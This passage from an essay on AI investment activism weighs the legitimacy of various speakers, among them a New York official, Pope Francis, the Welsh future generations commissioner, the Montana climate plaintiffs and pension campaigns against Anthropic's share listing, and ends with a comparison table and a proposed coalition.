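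Levine gave investors a reason to hesitate but did not ask them to stay out. His request concerned the date of the listing, so Anthropic could have met it by listing its shares a year later. Anthropic made up about 0.002 per cent of the city pension funds' assets, so selling would have cost retired teachers almost nothing. However, Levine's authority is limited to New York, and a patient in Lagos who hopes for a cure has never had a chance to vote against him.

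Religious leaders reach more people but have a weaker mandate to speak for them. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged nations to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI. He led about 1.4 billion Catholics, many of them in poor countries whose people AI companies and pollsters seldom consult. They had not chosen him or discussed AI before he spoke. Tutu also called for sanctions without a mandate from his church.

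Francis addressed governments, not shareholders. A church could go further than its leader did, because it has investments of its own. The American bishops adopted a policy of divestment over South Africa, and a diocese could sell its own AI shares in response to Francis's message.

### Speakers for people not yet born

A 2015 Welsh law created the Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to protect people who do not yet exist. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can examine how councils, health boards and the ministers take account of the future, and can make recommendations to them. They must publish their responses, and they must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to.

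The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised a plan for a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her advice counted. The office can reliably make a public body explain itself. For example, it could ask a Welsh council that runs a pension fund whether it had considered people in 2150 before investing in AI. The office has no power over a company in San Francisco. If the commissioner misjudges what future people need, only living ministers can correct her.

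People at risk can also sue. In 2020 Rikki Held, whose family has a ranch in Montana, and 15 other young people sued the state over its support for fossil fuels. They relied on the state constitution's promise of a clean and healthful environment for "present and future generations". In August 2023 a judge ruled for them and struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when approving projects. The Montana Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

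The plaintiffs won by proving that climate change was already harming them, for example through wildfire smoke that made their asthma worse. The court did not recognise them as representatives of people not yet born. The ruling changed what officials must consider but did not close any mines. A similar case about superintelligence would be harder to win, because few constitutions include a right to protection from dangerous machines and young plaintiffs could not prove injury from a catastrophe that has not happened.

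In November 2026 four American nonprofits tried another way round this problem. The consumer group Public Citizen and three organisations concerned with online and AI safety sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reported. They argued that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits said they had diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatened.

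They had to present the end of the world to the court as a cost to their own budgets. If they win, the court's order will protect everyone, including patients who do not want it. Those patients can ask the judge to hear them, an option Evalina Diko did not have when American and British buyers stopped buying her cannery's pineapples.

### Campaigns aimed at investors

At least one campaign has asked investors to keep their money out of AI. Stop Funding Billionaires is a coalition of unions, student groups and community organisations, according to Infobae's *Activistas protestan contra la salida a bolsa de Anthropic* (2026). In a petition, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, the coalition and four other sponsors asked banks, institutional investors and the managers of public funds to boycott Anthropic's share sale, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and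 promise not to rescue AI companies with taxes or retirement savings. The sponsors included the American Association of University Professors, a union and professional body whose members have their own pensions.

This was a request not to buy, like Columbia's pause on buying South African shares in 1984, and did not require funds to sell what they already had. The police arrested five protesters outside Anthropic's New York office that month, including Jonathan Westin, the campaign's organiser. Investors still ordered several times as many shares as the company was offering.

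The campaign speaks mainly for workers with retirement savings, and the danger it describes is that they will lose money. Jose Gonzalez, one of its activists, said that "teachers, firefighters, and civil servants will pay for that loss" if the AI boom collapses. The campaign argued that index funds would buy Anthropic's shares automatically while early investors cashed out.

The loss from Anthropic alone would be small. Vanguard, the fund manager, estimates that the company would make up 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of its total US stock market fund, according to Infobae. A teacher with $100,000 in that fund would own $50 to $150 of Anthropic, and could lose no more than that if the company failed. Anthropic could not join the S&P 500, the index most retirement plans use, before late 2027. The campaign has a stronger case about AI companies as a group, which make up a much larger share of most people's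 savings.

Its financial argument is also in tension with the one about catastrophe. The campaign warned savers that AI companies might be worth less than their price, whereas people who fear superintelligence worry that the companies will do what they promise. If Anthropic's shares doubled, Gonzalez's teachers would have less to complain about, but the danger to their lives might be greater. Some of the protesters connected the two arguments. Common Dreams reported that one who was arrested outside the Nasdaq building on the day trading began wanted the industry to go without bailouts and to "freeze reckless AI development". But a trustee who cited the campaign as a call about extinction would be relying on its second theme.

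Other investor campaigns have narrower targets. Tucker (2026) reported in *Your pension, Palantir’s war machine* that leaders of Britain's university staff union wanted the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the country's largest private pension fund, to reconsider its £45 million holding in Palantir, an American firm that sells surveillance and military software. Members of a pension scheme have a strong claim to speak about their own savings, but this complaint was about war, and selling the Palantir holding would not affect the developers of the most capable general AI.

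Such a complaint might apply widely. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* counts at least 182 pension funds with money in companies developing high-risk AI. Most of the teachers and nurses who belong to these funds probably do not know this, so their silence, like silence in South Africa, is not a sign of approval.

Some shareholders prefer to keep their shares and question the companies. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking each company to report what it earns from its spending on AI (SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*). It can only do this while it or its allies own shares. If they all sold, the companies would lose some of the shareholders who challenge them most.

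The groups most worried about extinction have mainly put pressure on people other than shareholders. In July 2026, Stop the AI Race led about 400 protesters through San Francisco with a single demand, that each company's chief executive promise to pause if every other major developer did the same (Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026)). At a smaller march in September, the group also called for a global treaty and urged employees to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

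PauseAI, an international protest group, came nearer to economic pressure in December 2025, when a protest it held in Amsterdam urged the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying the developers of superintelligence. ASML sells chipmakers the machines that print advanced chips, so it would have to restrict its customers' customers. PauseAI acknowledges how few people it can claim to represent, whereas COSATU began with nearly 450,000 paid-up members. In an appeal for support, PauseAI wrote that politicians face no body of voters who care about extinction from AI, and it offered to build one. It had organised in more than 15 countries on $600,000 since 2023.

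### The candidates compared

In the table, "sharing the cost" means standing to lose something if investors withdrew or AI development slowed. Everyone listed would also share the danger if AI escaped human control.

| Speaker | Authorised? | Answerable? | Sharing the cost? | Accepted by the group? | Asked investors to withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers' union in Nairobi | Yes, by its members | Yes | Yes, they could lose work | By its members | No: the workers wanted fair treatment |
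| Artists, bereaved families, data-centre neighbours | For their own losses | Only to themselves or their organisations | Some artists would lose licence fees | On their own harms | No: they wanted payment, safeguards or clean air |
| Palestinian boycott committee | Partly, by the organisations behind it | To those organisations | Some Palestinians would | Disputed | Yes, but over Israel's conduct |
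| People who answer polls | For themselves only | No | Yes, but the questions did not say how | Not applicable | Nobody asked them |
| AI company employees | No: they signed as individuals | No | Yes, some of them heavily | Unclear | No: they wanted tools for pacing |
| Signatories of October 2025 | No | No | Little | Polls suggest broad sympathy | No: they wanted a ban |
| Mark Levine | Yes, by New York's voters | Yes | Little | In New York | No: he wanted the company to wait |
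| Pope Francis | No, not on AI | Weakly | Little | Unclear | No: he wanted a treaty |
| Wales's commissioner | By living ministers | To living ministers | Little | The unborn cannot say | Can only advise Welsh public bodies |
| Plaintiffs in Montana | For themselves | To the court | Not tested on AI | The unborn cannot say | No: their case was about climate |
| Stop Funding Billionaires | Partly, by its member groups | Partly | Yes, through members' pensions | Unclear | Yes, mainly over savings |

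The two speakers who asked investors not to invest were mainly concerned with something other than losing control of AI. The people who spoke most directly about losing control wanted governments or the companies to act.

### A coalition of speakers

A professors' union, the data workers in Nairobi, several hundred AI employees and a group of bereaved parents could write to pension funds together, asking them to put no new money into any developer that refuses to let outsiders check its safety.

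The case for such a coalition is that its members would make up for one another's weaknesses. Professors can agree to a lower return on their own pensions, so some of the people who would lose money would have consented. Employees can testify about what the systems do. A joint committee could tell supporters what to ask for and when to stop, as the Palestinian committee does. Lutuli, Naicker and Brown led different groups with different motives, and their 1959 appeal was stronger because all three put their names to it. People who disagree about most things are less likely to make the same mistake, so a joint appeal from data workers and the engineers who profit from their labour would deserve attention.

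But a coalition can speak only for the people its members could already speak for. If parents may speak about their children and professors about their pensions, joining a coalition does not let either group speak for a patient waiting for a cure. Whoever assembled the coalition would also choose its members, as van Rensburg chose whom to ask in 1959, and would probably leave out a patients' association that wanted faster progress.

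The members want different things as well. Data workers want better jobs in the industry, authors want licence fees from it, and many scientists want it to stop building its most ambitious product. A demand they could all sign might be too mild to achieve anything, like the selective sanctions that COSATU rejected. A stronger demand would lose the data workers' support first, since they have the least money to fall back on.

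These objections defeat a coalition that claims to speak for humanity, but they are weaker against one that asks only for what its members are entitled to give. If the professors' union put the question to a vote, with an honest estimate of what excluding AI shares might cost, its members could instruct their pension funds with as much authority as COSATU's delegates had over their own federation. The coalition could also invite a patients' association and publish its answer, even if it was no. Some patients might accept a short delay in general AI if investment in drug research continued, and their agreement would help the campaign more than another thousand signatures from scientists.
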